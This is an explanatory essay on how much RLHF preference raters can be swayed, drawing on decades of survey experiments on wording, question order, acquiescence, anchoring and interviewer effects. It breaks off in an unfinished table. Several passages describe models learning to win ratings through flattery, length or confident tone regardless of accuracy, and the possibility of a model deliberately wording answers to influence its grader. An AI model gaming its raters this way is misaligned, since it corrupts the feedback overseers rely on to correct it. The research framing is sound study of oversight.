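# How susceptible are human feedback raters to influence by the system they rate?

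## What do feedback raters do, and what counts as influencing them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not reliably helpful, honest or safe. In RLHF, which comes afterwards, people compare answers the model has written, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to write answers that the second one scores highly.

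Raters are the people who compare the answers. Their ratings are used to train the system that wrote those answers, so anything besides the answers' merit that affects the ratings also affects the training. Survey researchers face a related problem, and for about eighty years they have measured how the wording of a question, the person asking it and the pressure of other people's opinions change what respondents say. How much of that experience applies to raters depends on what raters do.

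### One label, from prompt to retrained model

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their bread comes out dense and asks why. The model produces two answers. In three sentences, Answer A says that the dough probably needed longer to rise and explains how to check. Answer B compliments the user on taking up baking, lists nine possible causes under separate headings, and is wrong about two of them. A rater reads both and picks one. The record of that choice, such as "B better than A", is a preference label.

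Raters work from instructions, which developers normally keep private. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert names the 2022 instructions for OpenAI's InstructGPT as one of the first public examples. They give raters pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. The rating interface also affects what raters can express. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so a rater with no preference still had to lean one way, whereas Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, allows a tie. Most developers then reduce graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", so a rater who barely preferred B leaves the same record as one who thought A was useless.

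*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the simplest version of RLHF into four steps. Raters first rank outputs. If several people judged the same item, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

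The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The probability P that a rater picks answer A over answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two answers and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. The developer starts with the raters' recorded choices but no scores, and adjusts the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible.

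The formula does not represent why a rater chose an answer. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is friendlier, and raters pick the friendlier one 60 per cent of the time. The best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so the reward model learns to add about 0.4 points for friendliness. Lambert lists the factors that the single score combines: helpfulness, honesty, format and length, but also the rater's psychology and culture, the interface, and the way the comparison was framed.

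The reward model then scores new answers that no person has read, so the 0.4 applies to all of them. The retrained model may write the answers for another round of comparisons. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but they depend on the labels just as much.

### Where human labels still enter training

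Human data drove much of the progress around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Developers now also rely heavily on two other signals. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether an answer matches the correct one or a program passes its tests. Elsewhere, developers can ask another AI model to compare responses. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, while AI feedback costs less than a cent. Lambert also describes AI feedback as having become the default.

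Developers still use human labels for hard judgements that have no automatic check. According to Lambert, later research favours sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI, and the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Developers also need human ratings to test AI judges, because they have to show that an AI judge agrees with human judges before they can trust it. A weakness that raters share can therefore reach a model through an AI judge that was trained on their ratings or validated against them.

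Company documents from 2026 support this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers, hired through data platforms, who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In its notice on model training, Anthropic says human reviewers evaluate several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It uses their ratings alongside Constitutional AI, which trains the model to follow written principles. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from the company and its vendors, including work by experienced professionals, as well as interactions in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. These documents don't show how much of a finished model's behaviour comes from preference labels. Lambert calls the link from instructions to data to behaviour largely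 unaudited.

These documents describe two groups of raters. Annotators are paid to rate under instructions, often with checks on their work. Users are people using the system for their own purposes who happen to give feedback, by pressing a thumbs-up button or choosing between two replies that ChatGPT shows side by side. User feedback can also enter training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on chats from its commercial products when a customer sends feedback with the thumbs buttons. The baker in the example may be swayed by a stake in the bread and a recent compliment, while an annotator has neither but may be tired after forty comparisons.

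Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is the reverse. The noise is undisputed, but whether the bias is small depends on how easily an answer can sway the people reading it.

### Rating as a form of survey response

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described one approach to alignment as asking people a very large number of questions about what they want and training on the answers. They expected different ways of asking to interact differently with human biases, and called for experiments on people to find out how. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, compared labelling with surveys in detail, describing a labeller given a prompt and a closed set of options as much like someone filling in a web questionnaire.

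In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because it both gathers opinions and decides which outputs a system may produce. They read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and find that current practice falls short of survey standards on construct validity (whether a question measures what it is meant to measure), on defining the population, and on aggregating and interpreting the answers. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, name five bottlenecks in human supervision and list biased, context-sensitive judgement first. Voudouris and Roberts-Gaal also wrote a workshop proposal with other co-authors, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, which asks what human feedback signals measure.

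What survey research offers first is an account of what happens between a question and its answer. Eckman and colleagues set out a standard model with four steps, which fit the bread example without much forcing:

- Comprehension. The rater works out what "better" means here. One person hears "more informative", another "more encouraging".
- Retrieval. The rater calls up what they know about baking, and whatever they still remember of answer A by the time they finish answer B.
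- Integration. They weigh the considerations against each other, perhaps two doubtful causes against seven useful ones.
- Mapping. They turn the resulting view into a point on the scale provided.

People do not always take the steps in order. A look at the response options can send a respondent back to reinterpret the question.

All four steps take effort, and respondents economise by satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with less effort than a careful one needs. Eye-tracking studies that Eckman and colleagues cite show that respondents leave some options in a list unread. Respondents also tend to skip instructions, and they take more shortcuts as a survey gets longer. A rater late in a long queue of similar pairs might satisfice by judging answer B on its headings and opening line.

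Sometimes a respondent has no opinion, and careful thought would not reveal one. An answer given in that state is called a non-attitude. The political scientist Philip Converse showed in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions again months later, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly with their earlier ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to feedback in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. A rater who scores a routine greeting very differently on different occasions probably has no preference about it.

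They distinguish this from a constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Such a preference has real content, but it can shift with the setting. In one classic finding, people choose A over B when comparing them directly but give B the higher score on a numerical scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters' preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better, and less stable in judgements about harm, neutrality or emotional support. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. That is a large share, but it shows only how much the verdict depends on which raters are included. The raters who remained may not have been right.

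Random inconsistency among raters affects RLHF differently from influence that pushes them in the same direction. If a tenth of raters choose at random and nine in ten of the others prefer one answer, that answer still wins 86 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model learns the right order with a somewhat smaller gap. A bias that raters share does not average out, and collecting more labels only reinforces it. Raters who construct their preferences while judging are open to this kind of bias because something has to bring the relevant considerations to mind, and the most prominent text in front of them is the answer they are rating.

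### Where the likeness ends

Eckman and colleagues acknowledge several differences between surveys and rating tasks. Surveys mostly ask people about their own lives and opinions, vary the questions, and end after a set number of them. Raters judge something other than themselves, in the same format each time, and often continue until they decide to quit. They therefore have more opportunity to get bored and to let one item affect how they judge the next. A survey estimates a quantity, such as the share of adults without health insurance, so a mistaken answer distorts only that estimate. Preference labels train a model to predict ratings of answers that nobody has rated, so the model learns recurring mistakes and applies them to new answers.

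For influence, though, the most important difference is who produced the thing being judged. When a pollster asks about a politician, the pollster writes the question without the politician's involvement. In RLHF, raters judge text produced by the same system that their ratings will shape. Training makes whatever earns high ratings more common, so after enough of it the system's answers resemble those of a party that gains from approval, whether or not the system wants anything.

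Survey methodology has mostly looked for influences outside the thing being judged. Instrument effects come from the wording, order, layout or response options of a question, interviewer effects from who asks it or how, and demand effects from the respondent's guess about what the asker wants. Researchers can rewrite a question or replace an interviewer without changing the subject of the survey. But when an answer includes a compliment to the rater, they cannot remove the compliment without changing what the rater is judging.

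The rater may also know less than the system does. The problem statement in AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda assumes that the model has more expertise on the task than the people judging it. Survey respondents answering questions about themselves usually know more than the people asking.

### What counts as influence

Influence is a change in a rating caused by something other than the quality the rater is supposed to judge. Persuasion by good reasons doesn't count. Suppose the rater believes that dense bread comes from too little yeast. Answer A mentions that dough which springs straight back when pressed needs longer to rise, and the rater picks A because they have seen this in their own baking. The answer has changed the rater's mind and improved the label. If the rater instead picks B because of the compliment, or because its nine headings make it look thorough, that is influence,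 because neither reason concerns the quality of the advice.

One way to draw the line is to ask whether the rater would stand by the choice if they had been told about the bias and had unlimited time and all the relevant knowledge. Irving and Askell discuss a standard of this kind, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, as a definition of successful alignment, but admit that it may not be well defined for real people. Nobody can run this test in full, so experimenters approximate it by changing one feature of an answer while holding its content fixed, or by using questions with known answers and counting how often raters accept a wrong one.

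The definition also depends on what the label is for, which Coyne argues developers rarely make explicit. Raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or a representative group of raters may have some authority to decide how the system should behave. If raters are applying the judgement of designers who wanted accuracy above all, a preference for B's warmth is a mistake. If they have authority over the system's manner, the same preference may be what the public has decided it likes. A rater who takes a false claim for a true one has made a mistake under nearly any of these interpretations.

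Some surface features may help raters judge an answer. AISI notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. A confident tone would be a useful cue if confident answers were more often right. But if raters reward the tone whether or not the answer is right, training encourages the model to use it in wrong answers too.

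Whether a feature of an answer counts as influencing raters therefore depends largely on how it got there. It may be accidental, as when a model writes two answers and one happens to be longer.

Training may instead have strengthened the feature because it won ratings before. Irving and Askell observed that a system that learns from human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer, so it can mislead without intending to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research. It argues that on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, the agents' output will contain undetected errors even when they are not scheming, and it gives optimisation pressure as one reason to expect worse from them than from human researchers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human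 Feedback* (2025) argues more broadly that RLHF makes language models more persuasive.

Deliberate strategy is a stronger claim. It means that the system represents that someone or something is grading it, and chooses its wording to affect the grade. Anthropic's review of training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on "verbalized grader awareness", so developers do at least look for signs that a model is aware of its grader.

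A preference label reads "B better than A" whether the winning feature arose by accident, through training, or from a strategy of the model's. To separate accident from training, researchers have to compare models before and after RLHF, or models trained with different rewards. Evidence of strategy has to come from the system's reasoning or internal workings. A rater who mistakes length for thoroughness will do so in all three cases, so experiments on people can measure how susceptible raters are without first settling what goes on inside the model.

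## How far do wording, order and response options move survey answers?

Survey researchers measure susceptibility with split-ballot experiments. They randomly divide a sample in half, give each half a different version of a question, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, a gap too large for sampling error must come from the question. The gap shows only the net effect. If a new wording pushes 15 people in 100 towards "yes" and 5 towards "no", the gap is only 10 percentage points, although the wording affected 20 people.

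### Wording

In the best-known split-ballot experiment, in 1940, Donald Rugg asked half of an American sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and asked the other half whether it should forbid them. Although not allowing speeches should mean the same as forbidding them, 75 per cent would not allow them and only 54 per cent would forbid them, according to Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?* Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, give the same results as 62 and 46 per cent. The two pairs are compatible if the higher figures exclude the roughly one in six people who had no opinion and the lower figures include them. The gap would then be 21 points among people with an opinion and 16 points among all respondents.

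Schuman and Presser found the asymmetry again in the 1970s, and it has since appeared on other subjects. Frankovic reports that in New Zealand in 1989, 13 per cent agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31 per cent disagreed that it should forbid them. In the United States that year, 19 per cent would forbid marriages between black and white people, but 32 per cent would not allow them. However, the gap was one percentage point for a speech by an admitted communist.

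*Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reviews this literature and reports that an earlier meta-analysis by Holleman found a large average gap between the "forbid" and "allow" wordings, though results varied so much that some experiments showed the reverse. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* attributes the gap to how respondents translate their attitude into the answers on offer, and holds that both questions draw on the same attitude. Someone mildly uneasy about the speeches may answer "no" to both, because allowing sounds like approval and forbidding sounds harsh. In the four-step model of answering, this difference arises at the mapping step.

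Klein and colleagues reran Rugg's question as part of a project that repeated thirteen psychological effects in 36 samples totalling 6,344 participants. They report the expected result in 97 per cent of the samples, but their pooled effect size implies a gap of about 70 percentage points, more than three times Rugg's. A coding error could produce a gap that large. If most people favour free speech, comparing "yes, allow" with "yes, forbid" gives a large difference even when wording has no effect. The figure is best left out of any estimate of the effect's typical size.

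Kamoen and colleagues also ran twelve experiments, which resemble feedback work more closely than most polling does. Dutch participants read a text, such as a patients' magazine or an appeal for organ donors, and then rated it. For example, some judged whether it was "personal", some whether it was "impersonal", and some placed it on a scale between the two. Five of the thirteen word pairs showed an effect that held across studies, and in all five, readers rated the text more favourably when the question used the negative word. Asking about "impersonal" rather than "personal" made ratings 0.59 points more favourable on a scale of about seven points. The effect varied enough between studies that a single new study could easily miss it.

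Other experiments only add a word with pleasant associations to the question. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked whether a person should be allowed to speak publicly against churches and religion, and 65.8 per cent of Americans said yes. When they asked about allowing "the freedom to speak", 71.7 per cent said yes. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this between 2013 and 2015 with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The American effect had shrunk to 2.8 points. Answers shifted by 3.5 to 8 points in Canada, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Germany, with no detectable effect in the other six countries.

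Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss has moved answers further. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected result. Among the original students, 72 per cent chose the certain programme when told that 200 people would be saved, but only 22 per cent did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During The COVID-19 Pandemic* (Peyton, Huber and Coppock, 2022) reports a pooled effect of 29 percentage points in earlier studies and 15 in its own five online replications.

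Two wordings can also produce different answers because respondents take them to mean different things, which is not an instrument effect. Americans support more spending on "assistance for the poor" than on "welfare", by about a full standard deviation in interview surveys and less than half that in online ones. Peyton and colleagues cite evidence that people take the two labels to mean different programmes. When the same respondents answered both questions, they saw no need to make the answers match, and they may have been correctly answering two different questions.

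### The order of questions

The usual illustration of a question-order effect is a 1948 experiment by Hyman and Sheatsley. In it, 37 per cent of Americans said that Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States and send news home. When interviewers first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73 per cent said so. People who have just claimed this right for American reporters find it awkward to deny it to Communist ones. The 36-point difference is among the largest question-order effects on record.

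The effect is real, although later estimates are smaller. Peyton and colleagues pooled the original study and two replications from the 1980s to get an estimate of 30 points, and found 25.5 in their own online sample. Klein and colleagues, who replaced the Soviet Union with North Korea or another suitable country, detected the effect in only 36 per cent of their samples. It was clear when they combined the samples, and its size works out at no more than about 15 points. Many of the samples had around a hundred people, too few to detect a shift of that size reliably. A developer who tried two questionnaires on a hundred raters would probably miss the effect too.

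The best evidence on more ordinary order effects comes from *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018). The researchers repeated two classic experiments on 25,640 people selected at random from the populations of twelve countries.

Respondents in the first experiment said whether labour unions and businesses should each be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. In 1947, about 13 per cent of Americans would allow business spending when asked about businesses first, compared with about 24 per cent when asked about unions first. In the new surveys, the rise was 4 to 6 percentage points in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, where the public was more sympathetic to union spending than to business spending. Order made no difference in samples from Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people viewed the two about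 equally.

The second experiment produced larger shifts, on a subject people care about a great deal. Respondents said whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. In the United States in 1979, support was 12.6 points lower when a question about a serious defect in the baby came first. Stark and colleagues found lower support in 13 of 14 new samples, the exception being Japan. The drops ranged from 3 points in Sweden to 21 in Germany, with a median of about 10. The usual explanation, that not wanting another child seems a weak reason compared with a birth defect, is incomplete, because the drop also appeared in Scandinavia, where people found the two reasons equally good.

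Order changed the level of support but hardly changed the ranking of countries. Across countries, support under one order correlated with support under the other at between 0.91 and 0.99. Silber and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between results with and without the word "freedom". For preference labels, a questionnaire that makes raters more generous to every answer by the same amount does not change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, but an effect that favours one kind of answer over another distorts training.

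### Agreeing, and choosing from a list

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Researchers detect it by giving some people a claim and others its opposite. In 2020 Hill and Roberts asked some Americans whether claims about the 2016 election campaign were true, such as that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump, and asked others about the negated claims. The share who accepted a claim exceeded the share who rejected its negation by about 15 points. Asking only about the original claims would therefore have made belief in false stories look more common than it was.

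A rerun in August 2025 showed that the size of the effect depends on who is answering. It was 12 points on the same commercial platform and 5 on a better-run panel. The original data had also seemed to show that people with postgraduate degrees were the most acquiescent, although decades of research had found them to be the least. That pattern vanished on the better panel. It probably came from careless or dishonest respondents who claimed degrees they did not have, some of whom passed the attention checks. Ratings bought from an online workforce and screened with the same checks may have the same problem.

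Whether respondents lean towards "yes" or "no" depends on the question. They tend to say "no" to both forms of the forbid/allow question, but Kamoen and colleagues report that agreement with both forms is more common for other word pairs, though far from universal. Eckman and colleagues describe respondents who notice that each "yes" brings follow-up questions and start answering "no" to finish faster.

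In longer lists, an option's position affects how often people choose it. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) analysed an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, in which people looked at a card listing thirteen qualities a child might have and picked the most important. Half saw the list in reverse order. People chose qualities more often when they appeared near the top, especially people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. Satisficing would produce this pattern if people stop at the first acceptable option. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people often favour the last one instead, which is freshest in memory. Raters usually work from a screen, so the advantage of the first option is more relevant to them.

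Response options can also move answers by suggesting what is normal. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment in which one group reported its daily television viewing on a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's scale ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". People given the low scale were less likely to report watching for more than two and a half hours. The pooled difference was at most about 24 points, and its effect size matched the original 1985 result. People seem to assume that the scale covers the normal range of behaviour and place themselves within it.

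### Answers without opinions

Offering "don't know" as an explicit choice has a large effect on who answers. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, asking people first whether they had an opinion typically led another fifth to a quarter to say that they had none. Eckman and colleagues describe a long-running debate about how to interpret this. One side holds that having no view is a legitimate answer, and that pressing people for a view lowers data quality. The other regards the option as an easy way to avoid the question for people who could have worked out an opinion. In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments and found support for the second view. Omitting the option did not make the opinions people gave less reliable. People with weaker cognitive skills were the most likely to choose "don't know" when it was offered, and people chose it more often towards the end of the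 interview.

Some people, though, will give an opinion on something that does not exist. In a study published in 1980, Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which was fictitious, should be repealed. About a third took a position. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

When Schuman and Presser asked people about real but obscure legislation, the answers tended to follow broader attitudes, such as trust in government, rather than being random. People apparently guessed what the law was and then judged their guess. A rater who sees an unfamiliar answer can do the same, guessing from its tone and layout.

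Converse's 1964 study of non-attitudes used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If opinions had been changing gradually, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse inferred that a minority held fixed views and that the rest answered as if by tossing a coin. Ghafouri and colleagues add that later studies found that such answers poorly predict behaviour and related attitudes.

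Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of this instability in people whose underlying attitudes were steady. Better questions would reduce the instability if Achen is right, but not if people have no attitude to measure. Constructed preferences fall between these two cases, since they can be unstable and still contain some information about the person.

### When an answer is already filled in

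Surveys that return to the same people sometimes show them their previous answers and ask whether those are still true. This saves effort and prevents spurious changes, such as a new job title recorded for someone who never changed jobs. However, Eckman and colleagues report that respondents tend to confirm the earlier answer instead of updating it, which leaves errors uncorrected. Some of these confirmations are accurate, because people's circumstances often stay the same. Researchers need a source other than the respondent, such as payroll records, to measure how many are wrong.

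Klein and colleagues tested a related tendency, anchoring, by giving participants a figure that was plainly too high or too low before asking them to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest. Estimates moved towards the figure in all 36 samples. The effects ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 for the question about foreign reporters. Few participants would have known the height of Everest, so they had little knowledge to weigh against the figure. The result may not apply to facts about respondents' own lives, but it suggests that a supplied answer influences people more than a change of wording does.

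### Who moves, and when

Converse's findings suggest that weak opinions are the easiest to move, and so does some polling on the Iraq war. Frankovic recalls that early in the war, more Americans called it worth the cost when the question mentioned removing Saddam Hussein than when it mentioned "the result of the war". In later polls the difference was small or absent, perhaps because people had made up their minds.

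Direct tests have mostly failed to support the guess that changes to a survey question have more effect on people with weaker opinions. Krosnick and Schuman (1988) examined 27 experiments in which respondents had also said how intense, important or certain their opinions were. People with weaker opinions were more likely to move to a middle option when the survey offered one, but most other changes of wording, form and order affected them no more than they affected people with strong opinions.

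The cross-national studies help to explain why. The question about union and business spending shifts answers only where people favour one of the two, because people who favour neither have nothing to correct when reminded to be even-handed. Adding "freedom" to a question shifts answers in countries that prize freedom. Silber and colleagues found a shift of 3.8 points where the national anthem mentions freedom and 0.2 where it does not, and surveys of how much people value being free showed the same pattern. In both cases the question changes the answer by bringing in something the respondent already cares about, so strong convictions can make the effect larger.

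Wording can also have less effect when respondents have another reason to choose, such as party loyalty. Peyton and colleagues reran a version of the disease problem in which the programmes carried either neutral or party labels. With neutral labels, describing the outcome as lives saved instead of deaths raised support for the certain option by 15 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans. When that option carried the other party's name, the effect fell to 5 or 6 points.

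Education gives people only limited protection from these effects. Stark and colleagues found a significant difference by education in only 2 of 44 tests on campaign spending, about as many as chance would produce. In the pooled data on abortion, the effect may be slightly smaller among better-educated people. Silber and colleagues found that the word "freedom" had less effect on highly educated people, perhaps because they thought of free speech without a prompt. Education seems to help when it leads people to think of something the question leaves out or gives them the patience to read a long list, but it helps little against an appeal to fairness.

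All this makes it hard to identify a resistant group of raters in advance. Klein and colleagues compared their thirteen effects and found that the size of a shift depended heavily on the effect and hardly at all on the sample, though most participants came from Western countries. For someone collecting feedback, the choice of question probably matters more than the choice of raters, provided the raters are paying attention.

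Famous results also overstate the effects a designer should expect. Peyton and colleagues compared their replications of four classic wording and order experiments with earlier estimates, and the new effects were between half and five-sixths as large. The table gives the typical and largest shifts, in percentage points, for manipulations that researchers have measured in several samples.

| Manipulation | Typical shift | Largest known shift | Conditions |
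|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" in place of "not allow" | Often 13 to 18, sometimes none | 21 (speeches against democracy, 1940) | Varies by topic, with occasional reversals |
| Adding the word "freedom" | 3 to 6 where it works | 8 (Germany) | Needs a public that values freedom and is not already nearly unanimous |
| Lives saved in place of deaths | 15 to 29 | 50 (original student sample) | Shrinks when the options carry party labels |
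| Asking first about a rival group | 4 to 6 for campaign spending, 15 to 30 for reporters | 36 (reporters, 1948) | Needs people who favour one side |
| Asking first about a stronger case | About 10 | 21 (abortion, Germany) | No drop in Japan; cause unsettled |
| A claim in place of its negation | 5 among careful respondents, 12 to 15 among careless ones | Nearly 25 (self-declared postgraduates on a poor panel) | Grows with inattention and false identities |
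| A higher range of response options | At most 24 | About the same | Appears even in reports of people's own behaviour |

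## How far do interviewers and social pressure move answers?

The experiments described so far mostly changed the question. When an interviewer asks the question, the answer can also depend on who the interviewer is, how they behave and who else is listening. Raters usually work alone on something like a web survey, with no interviewer. But a chatbot can do some things that trained interviewers avoid, such as praising the person or hinting at an expected answer, so how much these things influence answers matters for raters too.

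### Who asks the question

In Memphis in 1942, black and white interviewers asked black residents whether it was more important to concentrate on beating the Axis powers or to make democracy work better at home. Sixty-two per cent of those who spoke to a white interviewer chose beating the Axis, compared with 39 per cent of those who spoke to a black interviewer.

In Detroit in 1968, Howard Schuman and Jean Converse found that black residents gave white interviewers milder answers about militant protest and hostility towards white people than they gave black interviewers. But the interviewer's race made little difference to what they reported about discrimination, their living conditions or their own background. When Douglas Wilder, who is black, ran for governor of Virginia in 1989, Finkel, Guterbock and Borg found that white voters were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to express support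 for him to a black interviewer than to a white one.

The interviewer's gender has smaller and less consistent effects. *Gender-based Research and Interviewer Effects* (Guizzo-Altube and Scartascini, 2024) used surveys from 26 Latin American and Caribbean countries. Respondents were 4.5 percentage points more likely to tell a male interviewer than a female one that men make better political leaders. They were also over 5 points more likely to tell a male interviewer that a husband is justified in hitting a wife who neglects the chores or is unfaithful. An estimated 27 per cent of respondents would say this about neglected chores if men did all the interviews, compared with 19 per cent if women did.

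Across the region as a whole, the interviewer made no difference to answers on three other gender questions, which covered quotas for female candidates, whether children suffer when mothers work, and whether men have a greater right to scarce jobs. Guizzo-Altube and Scartascini suggest that the effect appears only when a question directly compares men and women, though the question about jobs does so. Results also differed widely between countries. On quotas, the effect reached 20 to 30 points in some countries, but in opposite directions.

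Some of this may come from how survey firms assign interviewers. Firms sometimes send men to areas they consider dangerous, where people may already hold more conservative views. A German panel survey avoids much of this problem because the same people spoke to different interviewers in different years. They still reported more egalitarian views to women. In Hungary, however, *He Said, She Said* found no direct effect of the interviewer's gender in 1,548 interviews.

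Guizzo-Altube and Scartascini offer a simple model of why answers move. Let v be the respondent's real opinion, w the opinion they attribute to the interviewer, and δ the weight they put on agreeing with the interviewer. The respondent chooses the answer x that makes (x − v)² + δ(x − w)² as small as possible, which gives:

x = v + γ(w − v), where γ = δ/(1 + δ)

Suppose someone's real opinion is 2 on a ten-point scale, they guess that the interviewer's is 7, and δ is 0.25. Then γ is 0.2 and they answer 3. Respondents change their answers only if they think the interviewer disagrees with them and they care about the disagreement. An interviewer's race or gender suggests an opinion on some subjects but not on most, which would explain why the effects concentrate on questions about the interviewer's own group. The guess can be wrong and still shift answers, as when respondents rely on a stereotype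 of what women think but men and women think the same.

The effect of the interviewer's gender disappeared when the respondent's husband or wife was present. We would expect this if respondents cared more about agreeing with a spouse than with a stranger. But spouses were present at fewer than one in ten interviews, so the estimate is imprecise.

### What interviewers do

Interviewers can also steer answers through their behaviour, often without meaning to. In 1929 the sociologist Stuart Rice described a survey that asked destitute men how they had become poor. An interviewer who supported Prohibition recorded drink as the main cause for 62 per cent of his men. A socialist colleague recorded it for 22 per cent and blamed industrial conditions more often. The men's own explanations leaned the same way, so the interviewers had probably influenced what the men said as well as what was recorded.

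Survey organisations responded with standardised interviewing. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) summarises its usual rules. Interviewers read each question exactly as written and record the answer as the respondent gives it. If the answer is inadequate, they follow up without suggesting another, for example by asking "Which of these comes closest to your view?" rather than the leading "So you're satisfied, then?" Interviewers often do not follow these rules fully, because training materials do not always explain how to apply them and few studies have tested whether training improves the way interviewers ask questions.

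An interviewer can shift people's answers with one word of approval. In telephone interviews that Hildum and Brown reported in 1956, the interviewer said "good" whenever a Harvard student gave an answer on one side of an issue, and the students' answers moved towards that side. Saying "mm-hmm" instead had no such effect, which suggests that people respond to approval and not merely to a sign that someone is listening.

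Rapport has a mixed reputation because it keeps people talking but also gives them a relationship to protect. *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), which came out of a long research programme at the American survey organisation NORC, includes case histories of individual interviews. In one, the respondent was absorbed in the questions and paid little attention to an interviewer with strong biasing tendencies, and the researchers found little bias. In another, the respondent enjoyed both the questions and the interviewer's company, and the bias was obvious. NORC concluded that bias comes from involvement with the interviewer, and that interest in the task does not prevent it. A few case histories cannot establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that engaged raters are independent.

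Interviewers' pace is harder to assess because researchers measure it in so many ways that their results are difficult to combine. Olson and colleagues report that interviewers speed up as they gain experience, which leaves respondents less time to understand a question.

Under strict neutrality, an interviewer may only repeat the question and so cannot correct a misunderstanding. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer may explain what the question means. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) compared the two styles in a national face-to-face survey. The conversational style produced more accurate answers to complex questions without substantially increasing the differences between interviewers, so explaining a question need not bias the answer.

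### How much of the variation comes from interviewers

Researchers usually summarise interviewer effects with the intraclass correlation, ρ. University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* defines it as the share of the total variance in answers that lies between interviewers:

ρ = variance between interviewers / (variance between interviewers + variance within interviewers)

ρ is 0 if the mix of answers differs between interviewers only by chance, and 1 if each interviewer's respondents all agree with one another but differ from every other interviewer's respondents.

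A small ρ can still do a lot of damage, because each interviewer speaks to many people. If each conducts m interviews, the variance of a survey average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.02 and 50 interviews per interviewer, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. Standard errors grow by a factor of √1.98, or about 40 per cent. A survey of 2,000 people is therefore only as precise as one of 1,010 people with no interviewer effect.

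For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, ρ also translates into percentage points. The total variance is 0.25, so a ρ of 0.02 means the variance between interviewers is 0.005, which is a standard deviation of about 0.07. A typical interviewer's share of "yes" answers would be about 7 points from the average, before sampling error. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

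| ρ | Typical distance of an interviewer from the average | Design effect with 50 interviews each | Effective size of a sample of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
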